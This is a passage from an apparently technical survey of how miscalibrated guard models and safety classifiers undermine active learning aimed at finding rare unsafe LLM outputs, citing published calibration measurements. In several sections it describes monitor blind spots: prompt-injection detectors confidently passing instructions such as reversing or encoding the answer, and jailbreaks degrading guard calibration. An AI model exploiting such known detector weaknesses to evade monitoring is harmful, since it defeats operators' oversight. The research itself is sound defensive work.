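| 60% | 0.69 | 1 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 2 | 0.98 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 3 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.50 | 1 |

Doubling the log-odds makes every score too extreme but leaves the order as a calibrated classifier would have it. Adding 4.6 reverses the order.

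### When every score is too extreme

If all the log-odds are too large, or too small, by the same factor, uncertainty sampling, choosing the highest scores and GALAXY still select the same batch from the pool. Temperature scaling, a standard fix that divides all the log-odds by one constant, therefore can't improve the batch when there are only two classes.

BALD doesn't have this protection, because it compares several versions of the classifier. Suppose two versions give one output probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and give another 0.5 and 0.002. The BALD scores are 0.16 and 0.30, so the second output ranks first. If both versions triple their log-odds, the scores become 0.72 and 0.31, and the first output ranks first.

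When outputs arrive in a stream, miscalibration changes how often the monitor requests labels. Suppose it requests a label whenever the score is between 0.3 and 0.7. If overconfidence doubles the log-odds, it requests labels only for outputs whose true chance of being unsafe is between 40% and 60%. If underconfidence halves them, the range widens to between 16% and 84%, which could use up the labeling budget early. The selective-sampling guarantee of Dekel and colleagues assumes that each of the monitor's confidence intervals contains the true value. If the intervals are too narrow, the guarantee fails, and the monitor stops requesting labels while the answer is still in doubt.

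Extreme scores can also destroy the ranking when many of them tie. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models, which are language models that classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. One gives only a verdict. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. The other writes out its reasoning first, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless inputs, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Uncertainty sampling would also have little basis for choosing which outputs to label, since nearly all of them tie.

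### When every score is shifted by the same amount

A constant shift usually comes from training on a different mix of classes from the one in the pool. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output x is unsafe are

P(x | unsafe) / P(x | safe) × π / (1 − π)

The first ratio measures how much more likely the output is among unsafe outputs than among safe ones. The second is the odds that an output is unsafe before anyone looks at it, which are 1 in a training set with equal numbers of each class and 1/99 at 1% prevalence. The classifier in the earlier example, which learned from a half-unsafe seed set, therefore overstated the odds by a factor of 99. That adds ln 99, or about 4.6, to every log-odds, which is the shift in the table. At 0.1% prevalence the factor is 999, and outputs that score 0.5 are unsafe only 0.1% of the time.

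*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and notes that Bayes' rule can correct it without retraining. Here, the operator would either divide the predicted odds by 99 or treat a score of 0.99 as the point of greatest uncertainty, because an output with that score has an even chance of being unsafe.

*Imbalanced classification*, a tutorial from the software company Probabl, shows the effect on a million simulated cases, 2.5% of them in the rare class. A logistic regression trained on all of them was well calibrated but flagged almost nothing at a threshold of 0.5, because the features weren't very informative and few cases had as much as an even chance of being positive. Probabl then discarded common cases until there were seven rare ones for every ten common ones, and retrained the model. Recall rose to 50%, with a precision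 of 6%, but the feature weights hardly changed. The difference was almost entirely in the intercept, the constant term in the log-odds.

Neither model would suit uncertainty sampling. The calibrated model scores almost no cases near 0.5, so there is little to select. Bayes' rule implies that cases the other model scores near 0.5 belong to the rare class about 3.5% of the time, barely more often than cases chosen at random.

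Some guard models have this shift built into their scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which compares how likely a text would be if it were unsafe with how likely it would be if it were safe. It converts the comparison into a probability by assuming that the classes are equally common, and half of its 40,000 training examples were unsafe. If its estimates were exactly right, a reply scoring 0.5 in traffic where 1% of replies are unsafe would have a 1% chance of being unsafe. Lek and colleagues point out that operators often don't know the true ratio of unsafe to safe texts, which they need to choose the best threshold.

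The simple correction for prevalence works only if the training examples of each class are typical of that class. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tried it after SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones, and found that ECE did not improve. SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. A keyword search for unsafe replies does the same, because it finds some kinds more easily than others. Correcting only for prevalence would therefore leave errors that differ between kinds of unsafe reply.

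Labels collected by uncertainty sampling need different treatment again, because the selection rule chooses outputs by their content, not their label. Suppose 30% of these labels are "unsafe", in a pool with 1% prevalence. Among outputs with the same content, the unsafe share is still the same in the training set as in the pool, so a flexible enough classifier could learn the right probabilities without any correction. Correcting its scores from 30% to 1% prevalence would give an output with a 50% chance of being unsafe a score of about 0.02.

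A guard can also lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to prevalence. *UniGuard* (2026) describes testing for this by giving the guard an input with no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, used a single space as the prompt. WildGuard gave it a 99.5% probability of being safe, and Llama Guard gave it 75.5%. One version of Aegis-Guard gave it only 29.4%, so it leaned towards unsafe. A guard's lean on real inputs may differ from its lean on a blank one.

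The bounds on label complexity assume that the training examples and future outputs come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when half of the seed set is unsafe but unsafe outputs are rare. The guarantees for selective sampling require a score of zero to mark the true boundary, so they fail when every score shifts by a constant. GALAXY's guarantee still holds under such a shift.

### When the error differs from one output to the next

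If the classifier overstates the risk of some outputs and understates the risk of others, even the ranking is wrong. Bui and colleagues produced this error deliberately on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They multiplied the network's raw scores for each image by a different random number, then used least-confidence sampling to choose ten images per round for 50 rounds. The final accuracy was lower than with their calibrated rule, which they attribute to choosing uninformative images. Random scaling is cruder than the errors of real classifiers, which tend to depend on the content being classified.

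A calibration check can miss such errors. Suppose 200 outputs score 0.5. Half are medical warnings, of which 5% are unsafe, and half are stories with real instructions hidden in the plot, of which 95% are unsafe. Overall, half of the 200 are unsafe, so the scores look perfectly calibrated.

Uncertainty sampling works well in this case because it selects both groups, and the labels teach the classifier to separate them. It works poorly when errors push scores away from 0.5. Suppose another 200 outputs score 0.05, of which 180 are cake recipes and 20 are coded instructions. None of the recipes and half of the instructions are unsafe, so the score again matches the overall unsafe share of 5%. But annotators won't reach the coded instructions, which are truly uncertain, until they have labelled everything closer to 0.5. Active learning therefore tends to correct errors that leave scores near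 0.5 but not those that push scores away from it.

Guard models make this kind of error when they judge a reply by its prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A guard judging only the reply should give nearly the same score both times.

| Guard | Average rise in "unsafe" probability with the unsafe prompt | Rise in share of replies flagged |
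|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 39 points | 42 points |
| WildGuard | 29 points | 31 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21 points | 21 points |
| LLaDA-Guard | 10 points | 6 points |
| NemoGuard | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | 1 point | 0 points |

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma largely avoid the problem by using separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. The other guards would overestimate how likely a chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests are to be unsafe, and annotators could spend much of their time confirming that refusals are safe. Liu and colleagues had also found that reply scores depended on the prompt in three versions of Llama Guard. When the reply was only a space, the average probability the guards gave that it was safe was about 63% after safe prompts and between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones.

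GALAXY's main theorem doesn't apply when errors vary in this way, because it requires a ranking in which the labels change at only one point. The guarantee of Dekel and colleagues requires one formula, with the same hidden weights, to give the right probability for every output. A classifier that is right about recipes and wrong about coded instructions doesn't meet that requirement either.

### When the classifier is confident about something unfamiliar

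Miscalibrated confidence is most harmful where the classifier has no relevant labels. Logistic regression can still be confident there because its log-odds are a weighted sum of features, so they keep growing as a feature grows, even beyond the largest value in the training data. If the classifier has learned that sympathetic words are a sign of safety, it could rate a reply that encourages self-harm in unusually warm language as safer than every safe reply in the training set.

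Temperature scaling can't move unfamiliar unsafe replies ahead of ordinary safe ones in the labeling queue. Raising an unfamiliar reply's score from 0.01 to 0.4 requires dividing its log-odds by about 11, and the same division gives a score of 0.4 to every ordinary safe reply that started at 0.01. The order of the queue doesn't change, so uncertainty sampling can still miss a whole cluster of unsafe outputs.

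In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how confident prompt-injection detectors are when they miss an attack. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a document to hijack the model that reads it, so these detectors screen inputs, not outputs. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts, then kept that threshold when testing on other collections, including jailbreaks and emails with instructions added at the end. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average confidence that a missed attack was harmless stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout. Three detectors from two vendors all confidently passed the same kind of instruction, such as an order to reverse the text of the answer or write it in code.

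These misses would be very hard for uncertainty sampling to find, and a committee of the three detectors would do no better on the instructions they all missed. The guarantees for disagreement-based learning don't cover a committee this small.

The guarantees from Dekel et al. and Plaut et al. allow for unfamiliar outputs, but they fail if the network represents an unfamiliar output with nearly the same features as a familiar one.

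### Why ECE hides errors on a rare class

ECE is a poor way to detect these problems when the class is rare. In the extreme case from the first section, a classifier that scores every output at 0.01 has an ECE of zero at 1% prevalence but detects nothing.

Biswas proves more generally that if a classifier scores m unsafe outputs close to 0, among N outputs in total, those misses add at most m/N to the expected calibration error (ECE), however confident the classifier was. Each miss raises the unsafe share in its score range by one over the number of outputs in that range. ECE weights the range by that same number divided by N, so each miss adds at most 1/N. At 0.1% prevalence, confidently missing every unsafe output adds at most 0.001 to the ECE.

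Prompt-Guard-2, one of Biswas's detectors, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 on 838 documents, 60 of which had scams or misinformation injected into them. Many people would accept that figure, but on the 60 attacks alone the ECE was 0.907. Attacks were so rare that even total failure on them could have added only 0.072 to the overall ECE.

Bui and colleagues' guarantee for their calibrated selection rule has a similar weakness, because it bounds the average calibration error. If the estimate of calibration error is unbiased and the average error on the labelled outputs is at most ε, then the average error on new data is at most ε plus √(L² ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n counts all the outputs, labelled or not, and L is the largest possible error. With 100,000 outputs, L = 1 and δ = 5%, the second term is about 0.004. At 0.1% prevalence, a classifier could confidently miss every unsafe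 output and stay within that bound.

One response is to measure errors separately for each class. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, showed that classifiers trained on imbalanced data can systematically underestimate the probabilities of rare-class items even when they seem well calibrated overall. They proposed computing the Brier score for each class, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. In *Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification*, for example, a logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.024 on women with normal results and 0.777 on women with high-grade abnormalities.

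However, a large error on the rare class doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. In a pool of 100,000 outputs with 1,000 unsafe, the calibrated classifier from the table of score bands gives the unsafe outputs an average score of only about 0.58, because 196 of them look safe and score around 0.002. Its Brier score is about 0.32 on the unsafe outputs and 0.001 on the safe ones, even though its scores match the frequencies in every band. The error of 0.907 that Biswas reports has the same limitation, since it is essentially the average distance of the attacks' scores from 1. Both measures reflect miscalibration and a lack of information together. That may be acceptable for active learning, since a low score keeps an unsafe output out of the batch whatever caused it, but recalibrating the scores won't necessarily help.

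A change that lowers the Brier score on the rare class can also make calibration worse. Training on balanced samples raises the predicted probability that each output is unsafe, which moves predictions closer to 1 for unsafe outputs but further from 0 for safe ones. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* found that rebalancing methods had a significantly lower Brier score on the rare class than its own method, which did better on the common class.

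Measuring calibration only on high scores can reveal errors that an average over all outputs hides. For the detector in the first section, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.011 over all outputs but 0.47 on the flagged ones. An operator could find such a gap by labelling a random sample of 100 flagged outputs, but the sample would give no information about unsafe outputs with low scores.

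### How well calibrated are guard models?

Guard models are the safety classifiers with the most published calibration measurements. Most answer with a word, "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers take the probabilities the model gives to the two words and rescale them to add up to 1.

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. They computed ECE by comparing each model's confidence in its verdicts with the share of verdicts that were correct. This differs slightly from the version defined earlier because it groups confidently passed replies with confidently flagged ones, so opposite errors on the two can cancel out. The calibration errors were still large. Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard, and on replies from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. On one prompt set, most verdicts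 from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

Each guard's ECE varied more between datasets than the averages show. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. Applying a temperature fitted on one dataset reduced WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to just 14.0%, so the main problem can't be overconfidence by the same factor on every dataset.

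In 2026, Lek and colleagues tested their own guard and 12 existing ones on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75%. Llama Guard 3 had an average of 9.5%, and a small version of Granite Guardian had the highest, at 25.8%. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best overall at ranking unsafe text, but its ECE was 13.8%, and 23.5% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

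These figures look better than the earlier ones, but the two studies also disagree about the same guards on the same datasets:

| Guard and dataset | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
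| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% |

The gap might be due to differences in the instructions given to the guard, the score ranges, or how words were converted into probabilities. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies, and the lower recent figures are weak evidence of progress. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that robustness training cut the ECE of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35–40%, but the average ECE across all the guards trained in the study was still 28.7%.

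Lek and colleagues also report negative log-likelihood, which is more sensitive to confident mistakes. The penalty for each output is −ln of the probability given to the correct label, so it is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 9.2 for 0.0001. A guard that always gave the correct label a probability of 0.5 would average 0.69. Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69, although it classified most texts correctly and its ECE of 12.7% was unremarkable, so some of its mistakes must have been extremely confident.

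Jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training, make calibration worse. Liu and colleagues tested the guard models on HarmBench prompts written by automated attacks and on the replies to those prompts. Expected calibration error (ECE) was generally higher on the prompts than on the replies, which is mildly encouraging for monitoring outputs. WildGuard classified the prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

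Overconfidence is unlikely to be the main cause of that combination. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same verdicts, more than half of the calibration error came from scores that were too hesitant. For active learning, hesitant scores are much less worrying than confident misses because they put jailbreaks near the front of the queue.

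Calibration also depends on which model wrote the reply. Liu and colleagues divided the HarmBench replies among ten chatbots:

| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) |
| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |

An operator who replaces the underlying chatbot may therefore find that a score of 0.5 no longer means what it did. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on replies from a single model generalise less well. The table also shows how ECE can mislead. Llama Guard had its lowest ECE on replies from Llama 2, but also its lowest F1, 44.4%. Perhaps Llama 2 gave so few unsafe replies that the easy safe ones dominated the ECE.

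*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found a related problem with an automated judge of jailbreak replies, whose confidence was a poor guide to its reliability. It rechecked 10% of the replies from 12 models, about 80 per model. The judge's agreement with the recheck was only weakly correlated with its average confidence (0.31, not statistically significant). Agreement was lowest on the models most vulnerable to jailbreaks, though those were also the smallest models, whose replies were often unclear.

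None of these figures measures a guard's calibration on live traffic, where unsafe replies are much rarer than in most benchmarks. Lek and colleagues built one of their test sets from prompts that each had a safe and an unsafe reply, so about half of its replies were unsafe. A guard with an ECE of zero on such a set would overstate the odds that a reply is unsafe by a factor of 99 in traffic where 1% of replies are unsafe, even if the safe and unsafe replies there were just like those in the test set.

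## Can unreliable uncertainty be repaired or worked around?

Most repairs compare the classifier's scores with labels, so they use up scarce labels that training also needs. A team can also avoid relying on the scores, for example by giving every output some chance of being labelled.

### Recalibrating after each round

Temperature scaling is the usual repair. It divides the log-odds by a temperature T, so a T of 2 turns a score of 0.98 into 0.875. *VOLTA* (2026) fits T by freezing the rest of the classifier and minimising the average negative log-likelihood on labels kept out of training. Training labels won't do because a network can fit its training examples so closely that its scores on them don't reveal its overconfidence. The loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple search finds the best value.

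When a safe/unsafe detector ranks a pool, changing the temperature doesn't change the batch, so the held-out labels used to fit it are wasted. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) relies on the related fact that no temperature moves an item across 0.5. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) reports a similar result for numerical predictions. In its experiment on predicting the formation energy of materials, multiplying every uncertainty estimate by one calibration factor barely changed active learning results. One type of estimate did no better than random selection under any of the calibration methods.

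With ten classes, a temperature can change the order of the items, so it could help. Bui and colleagues tested this on MNIST. After each round, they trained on 80% of the labels and used the other 20% to fit the temperature. Accuracy was significantly lower and calibration was worse than with their own method, which trained on every label.

Temperature scaling needs far more held-out labels when unsafe outputs are rare. If 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. If the sample contains none and the classifier scores all 400 below 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero. Fitting T then pushes every score towards 0 or 1, which makes an overconfident classifier even more confident.

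Correcting the log-odds with a fitted scale and shift can change which outputs a pool-based rule selects. Mussmann and colleagues refitted both after each round. But the shift is hard to estimate from few unsafe examples, because its standard error is at least about 1/√n, where n is the number of unsafe outputs in the held-out set. With four unsafe outputs, the corrected odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. With 100, the factor is about 1.2, but finding 100 at random takes about 100,000 labels. If the shift comes only from a known difference in prevalence, Bayes' rule corrects it without held-out labels.

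Published experiments can understate how many labels a method needs. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (Omar, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2026) gave each active learner 1,000 labels on six text-classification tasks, one of them toxicity detection. The learners also shared a validation set of 477 to 1,596 labels that didn't count towards the budget. A team looking for rare unsafe outputs would have to label that set too.

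*ActiveLab* uses cross-validation to avoid holding out labels. It splits the labelled data into parts, scores each part with a classifier trained on the others, and fits the temperature to those scores. The paper reports that this step improved several active learning methods. With ten unsafe examples and five parts, though, each classifier learns from only about eight unsafe examples. If a kind of harm has only one example, the classifier that scores it will have been trained on no examples of that harm.

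Changing how the classifier trains can also improve its scores. *CALICO* (2024) trains the classifier jointly with a generative model and needs no validation data for calibration. When Bui and colleagues tested it, it did only slightly better than least-confidence sampling, and in some settings did worse. Omar and colleagues compared retraining from the original pretrained weights in every round with continuing from the last round's classifier. Retraining gave better probabilities but took longer. Their schedule retrains in the early rounds, then continues from the last round's classifier once the classifier stops changing much. This kept a good part of the benefit and saved up to 49% of the retraining time. They say it is still unknown whether better calibration leads active learning to choose better examples. They also note that recalibrating the final classifier can't change which examples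 people have already labelled.

### Labelling the worst-calibrated outputs first

The calibrated rule of Bui and colleagues, called CUSAL, needs no held-out labels. It finds scores that disagree with the labels collected so far and sends more outputs with those scores to annotators. With two classes, one round runs like this:

1. Train the classifier on all the labels so far, then score the labelled outputs and the pool.
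2. For each pool output, estimate how often outputs with its score are unsafe. The estimate is a weighted average over the labelled outputs, counting an unsafe one as 1 and a safe one as 0.
3. Take the difference between that estimate and the pool output's own score. This is its estimated calibration error.
4. Select the outputs with the largest estimated errors. If several tie, take the most uncertain first.
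5. Label the batch and start again.

The weights in step 2 come from a kernel, a function that is large when two scores are close and small when they are far apart. For a pool output with score s, and labelled outputs with scores sᵢ and labels yᵢ, the estimated error is

| Σ k(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ k(s, sᵢ) − s |

Suppose the labelled outputs look like this:

| Score | Labelled outputs near that score | Unsafe among them | Estimated error |
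|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 4 | 0.01 |

Uncertainty sampling would select outputs that score 0.50. CUSAL starts with those that score 0.30, because 60% of the labelled outputs with that score were unsafe. Once the scores match the share of labelled outputs that are unsafe at every score, the estimated errors are all close to zero, and CUSAL selects outputs by uncertainty.

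The estimate has weaknesses when unsafe outputs are rare. It uses the training examples, whose scores are least likely to reveal overconfidence. If the network has memorised ten unsafe examples and scores them all at 0.98, the estimated error at 0.98 is about 0.02, even if only half the pool outputs with that score are unsafe. On MNIST, Bui and colleagues compared their estimate with one that used the pool's true labels, and the gap between the two shrank as labels accumulated. The estimate is therefore least accurate in the early rounds, when the team most needs it.

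The kernel estimate also relies on very few labels at a time. With the kernel width that Bui and colleagues chose, the estimate for a score near 0.5 depends almost entirely on labelled outputs within about 0.03 of that score. If there are only three such outputs and one is unsafe, the estimate is 33%, whatever the true share of unsafe outputs near that score.

Finally, CUSAL compares outputs only by their scores. The coded instructions in the last section had the same score as the cake recipes, 0.05, and 5% of the outputs at that score were unsafe. The estimated error is therefore zero, so CUSAL passes over the coded instructions, just as uncertainty sampling does. If annotators have labelled only recipes at that score, the estimated error is 0.05, which is still small. Bui and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the right value as labels accumulate. But the proof assumes that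 the unsafe share at each score is the same among labelled outputs as in the pool, and selection in earlier rounds can easily make the two shares differ.

CUSAL did well in experiments, especially early on. These are the MNIST results after about 120 labels, a quarter of the way through the rounds, and at the end, after about 420:

| Rule | ECE, 120 labels | Accuracy, 120 labels | ECE, 420 labels | Accuracy, 420 labels |
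|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.121 | 82.7% | 0.058 | 93.2% |
| Least confidence | 0.123 | 83.1% | 0.033 | 95.5% |
| BALD | 0.109 | 83.3% | 0.031 | 95.5% |
| BADGE | 0.111 | 85.3% | 0.032 | 95.7% |
| CUSAL | 0.089 | 86.7% | 0.030 | 95.9% |

The last section's test, which multiplied each image's raw scores by a random number, shows that bad scores can make uncertainty sampling less accurate. It doesn't show that CUSAL can correct such scores, because the test scrambled the scores used by least-confidence sampling, not CUSAL. A kernel that takes only an item's score as input couldn't recover the random number that multiplied it.

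The only test on deliberately imbalanced data was the CIFAR-10 comparison mentioned earlier, in which the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest. CUSAL finished with an accuracy of 65.0% and an ECE of 0.262, compared with 63.4% and 0.289 for least confidence. Adding a clustering step to vary the batch brought CUSAL to 66.5% and 0.244. These accuracies cover all ten classes, so they can rise without any improvement on the rarest. Even the best of these classifiers gave confidences that were off by an average of 24 percentage points. The imbalance is much greater at 0.1% prevalence, where safe outputs outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1 and nearly all of the score range may have no labelled unsafe output near it.

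### Does the guarantee survive retraining?

Bui and colleagues prove their guarantee for new data, described in the last section, by first bounding the calibration error on the pool. They assume that after training, the average error on the newly labelled outputs is at most ε, and conclude that the average over the rest of the pool is also at most ε. They argue that CUSAL selected the outputs with the largest errors, so the rest must have smaller errors on average.

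However, CUSAL selected those outputs by the old classifier's errors, while ε describes the new classifier. Suppose that before retraining, the average error was 0.30 on the selected outputs and 0.10 on the rest of the pool. Training on the selected outputs lowers their average error to 0.02 and lowers the average for the rest of the pool to 0.08. The assumption holds with ε = 0.02, but the conclusion is false.

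The conclusion would follow if the selected outputs were still at least as badly calibrated as the rest after the classifier had learned their labels. Training usually leaves them better calibrated than the rest, because it improves the fit most on the examples it uses. The proof also assumes that the selected outputs are the ones with the largest true errors, but CUSAL can only estimate those errors.

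The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. After about 120 labels on MNIST, the ECE on the unlabelled pool was 0.094 with CUSAL and 0.137 with least confidence. CUSAL can therefore improve calibration on a pool of common, distinct classes, but no comparable evidence exists for a rare unsafe class.

### Committees with very few unsafe examples

Another approach is to train several classifiers and see where they disagree, as query by committee and BALD do. This can help when the team has found only one or two examples of some kind of harm. Committees are often built with the bootstrap, which trains each member on examples drawn from the labelled set with replacement. If that set contains a single reply encouraging self-harm, about 37% of the members are trained without it, so the committee can disagree about similar replies.

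Suppose six of ten members score similar replies at 0.9 and the other four score them at 0.01. The BALD score is then 0.68 out of a possible 1, so these replies go near the front of the queue. If no such reply has been labeled, BALD still has the blind spot described in the first section.

The evidence on imbalanced data is discouraging. In the CIFAR-10 test above, BALD reached 62.8% accuracy, slightly below least confidence and only 0.9 percentage points above random sampling. Its ECE was no better than least confidence's. In Silcock and Löwe's experiments, BALD recovered less of the omitted hate speech than random sampling did. Singh, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Minority-class Examples With Uncertainty Estimates*, tried a committee method designed for imbalanced data, and it did significantly worse than random sampling.

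In the CIFAR-10 test, BALD estimated uncertainty by using dropout on a single network. Differences between the predictions of separately trained networks may be more useful, but training several networks multiplies the compute needed, and they still learn from the same labels.

### Mining the network's internal activations

Singh and colleagues argued that the last layer of a network is where most of the distortion arises. With few rare examples, its outputs for the rare classes are so weak that those for the common classes drown them out. The layer just before it, called the penultimate layer, may still represent rare items differently. Their method searches for rare items in four steps:

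1. Remove the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
2. Train a new last layer on the labelled data. Stop early so that it doesn't overfit, and use focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the layer gets wrong.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the new layer's outputs for the labelled data. Since most of that data is common, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the patterns of common classes.
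4. Run the pool through both, and label the items that the autoencoder reconstructs worst.

Unlike temperature scaling, a new last layer can change the ranking. In the experiments, removing the new layer made the search significantly worse on a set of everyday photographs.

The largest gains came on a version of CIFAR-10 whose training set had about four aeroplanes among 14,398 images. The area under the precision-recall curve was five to eight times as high as for the other methods. But the pool was balanced, so the two rare classes made up a fifth of it, and random sampling would have found many examples of them. The only naturally imbalanced pool came from a business that needed pictures of chocolate cakes. On that pool, the area under the curve was 21–87% higher than for the other methods, and the final detector was only about 3–7% better than those it was compared with.

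The method would also need changes for a safe/unsafe detector. The autoencoder looks for unusual patterns among ten or more class outputs, but a two-class detector produces essentially one number. A team could train a classifier to distinguish types of harmful and harmless replies, or apply the autoencoder to the penultimate layer. The second option might mostly find strange harmless replies, as Core-Set may have done on social media comments. Discriminative active learning also works on internal representations, but it accounts for how many outputs are in each region. Both methods fail if the network represents a new kind of harm in the same way as ordinary replies.

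### Giving every output some chance of a label

Importance weighting works around bad scores without trying to correct them. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use the following procedure for each output:

1. Choose a probability p of requesting its label. This can depend on the output and on all earlier labels.
2. Request the label with that probability.
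3. If the label arrives, add the output to the training set with a weight of 1/p.
4. Retrain the classifier to minimise the weighted loss.

An output with p = 1% has a 1 in 100 chance of entering the training set, where it counts as 100 outputs. On average it counts once, as it would if the team had labelled everything. The weighted error of any classifier is therefore an unbiased estimate of its true error.

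Weighting works only if every output has some chance of selection. Labelling only the top of a ranking gives the rest no chance, and no weight can make up for that. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore set a minimum selection probability. They prove that with any fixed minimum above zero, the procedure eventually finds the best rule in a finite set, whatever the data distribution. The result makes no assumption about the uncertainty estimates, so bad estimates slow learning but can't make the procedure settle on a worse rule.

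The floor requires many labels when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are unsafe and the classifier confidently scores all 100 as safe. They can then be found only through the floor.

| Floor | Labels used | Unsafe outputs found, on average | Chance of finding none | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100 |
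| 3% | 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 33 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.003% | 10 |

With a 1% floor, the team spends 10,000 labels, or about 83 hours at thirty seconds each, and on average finds one unsafe output, which gets a weight of 100. It may instead find none, so that the weighted training set represents no unsafe outputs, or two, so that it represents 200. The weighting is unbiased only in the sense that these errors cancel out over many repetitions. If the same kind of unsafe output keeps appearing at the same rate, the team will almost certainly find an example by sampling from ten million outputs, but that takes 100,000 labels.

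The formal guarantee is just as weak at this scale. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated error of every rule is within

(√2 / p_min) × √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true error, where p_min is the floor, N is the number of rules and T is the number of outputs. For a 1% floor, 1,000 rules, a million outputs and δ = 5%, this is about 0.46. A follow-up, *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, has a tighter bound based on the variance of the weights, which gives about 0.08 here. Never flagging anything has an error of only 0.0001, so neither bound can separate it from a perfect detector.

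The weights also magnify annotators' mistakes. An annotator who wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs would mark about 100 of the 10,000 as unsafe. With a weight of 100 each, these mistakes count as 10,000 unsafe outputs, while the one correctly identified unsafe output counts as 100. Relabelling only the outputs marked unsafe, as described earlier, would take about 200 more labels.

A large neural network that fits every training example perfectly has a weighted loss close to zero whatever the weights are, so a weight of 100 may hardly affect what it learns. The theorem assumes that training finds the rule with the lowest weighted loss in a fixed set, but many networks could tie for the lowest loss.

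The 2010 follow-up replaces the fixed floor with a calculated probability. For each output, the algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error so far and the best classifier that gives this output the opposite label. If their errors are nearly equal, the labels collected so far can't show which classifier is right about this output, so the algorithm requests its label. The larger the gap between the errors, the lower the probability of a request. A flexible network could change its prediction for one output without changing the others, so the gap would nearly always be close to zero and the algorithm would request almost every label. The paper's bound on the number of labels includes a term of about 2θν for each output, where ν is the lowest achievable error. For the short interval at 0.1% prevalence with ν = 0.001, that term is 2, so the bound allows a label for every output.

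Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested a version that needs only a committee. It trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data, then set p, the probability of requesting a label, between 10% and 100% based on how much the trees disagreed. On five standard datasets, it used 40% to 82% of the labels, and its error rate was at most one percentage point higher than that of a classifier trained on all of them. Those savings are modest, and with a minimum p of 10%, a million outputs would need at least 100,000 labels.

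Importance weighting also helps a team that expects to replace its classifier. Because the team knows each output's chance of selection, it can reuse the same labels to get an unbiased estimate of a completely different classifier's error. This isn't possible with labels chosen by ranking, like the ones that transferred poorly in Mussmann and colleagues' experiments, because they have no known selection probabilities.

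A floor can be worthwhile even if the weights have little effect on training, mainly because it can turn up a kind of unsafe output that the classifier, the committee and the people writing search terms all missed. Once annotators have found one such output, the team can search for similar ones with far less labelling than further random sampling would need.

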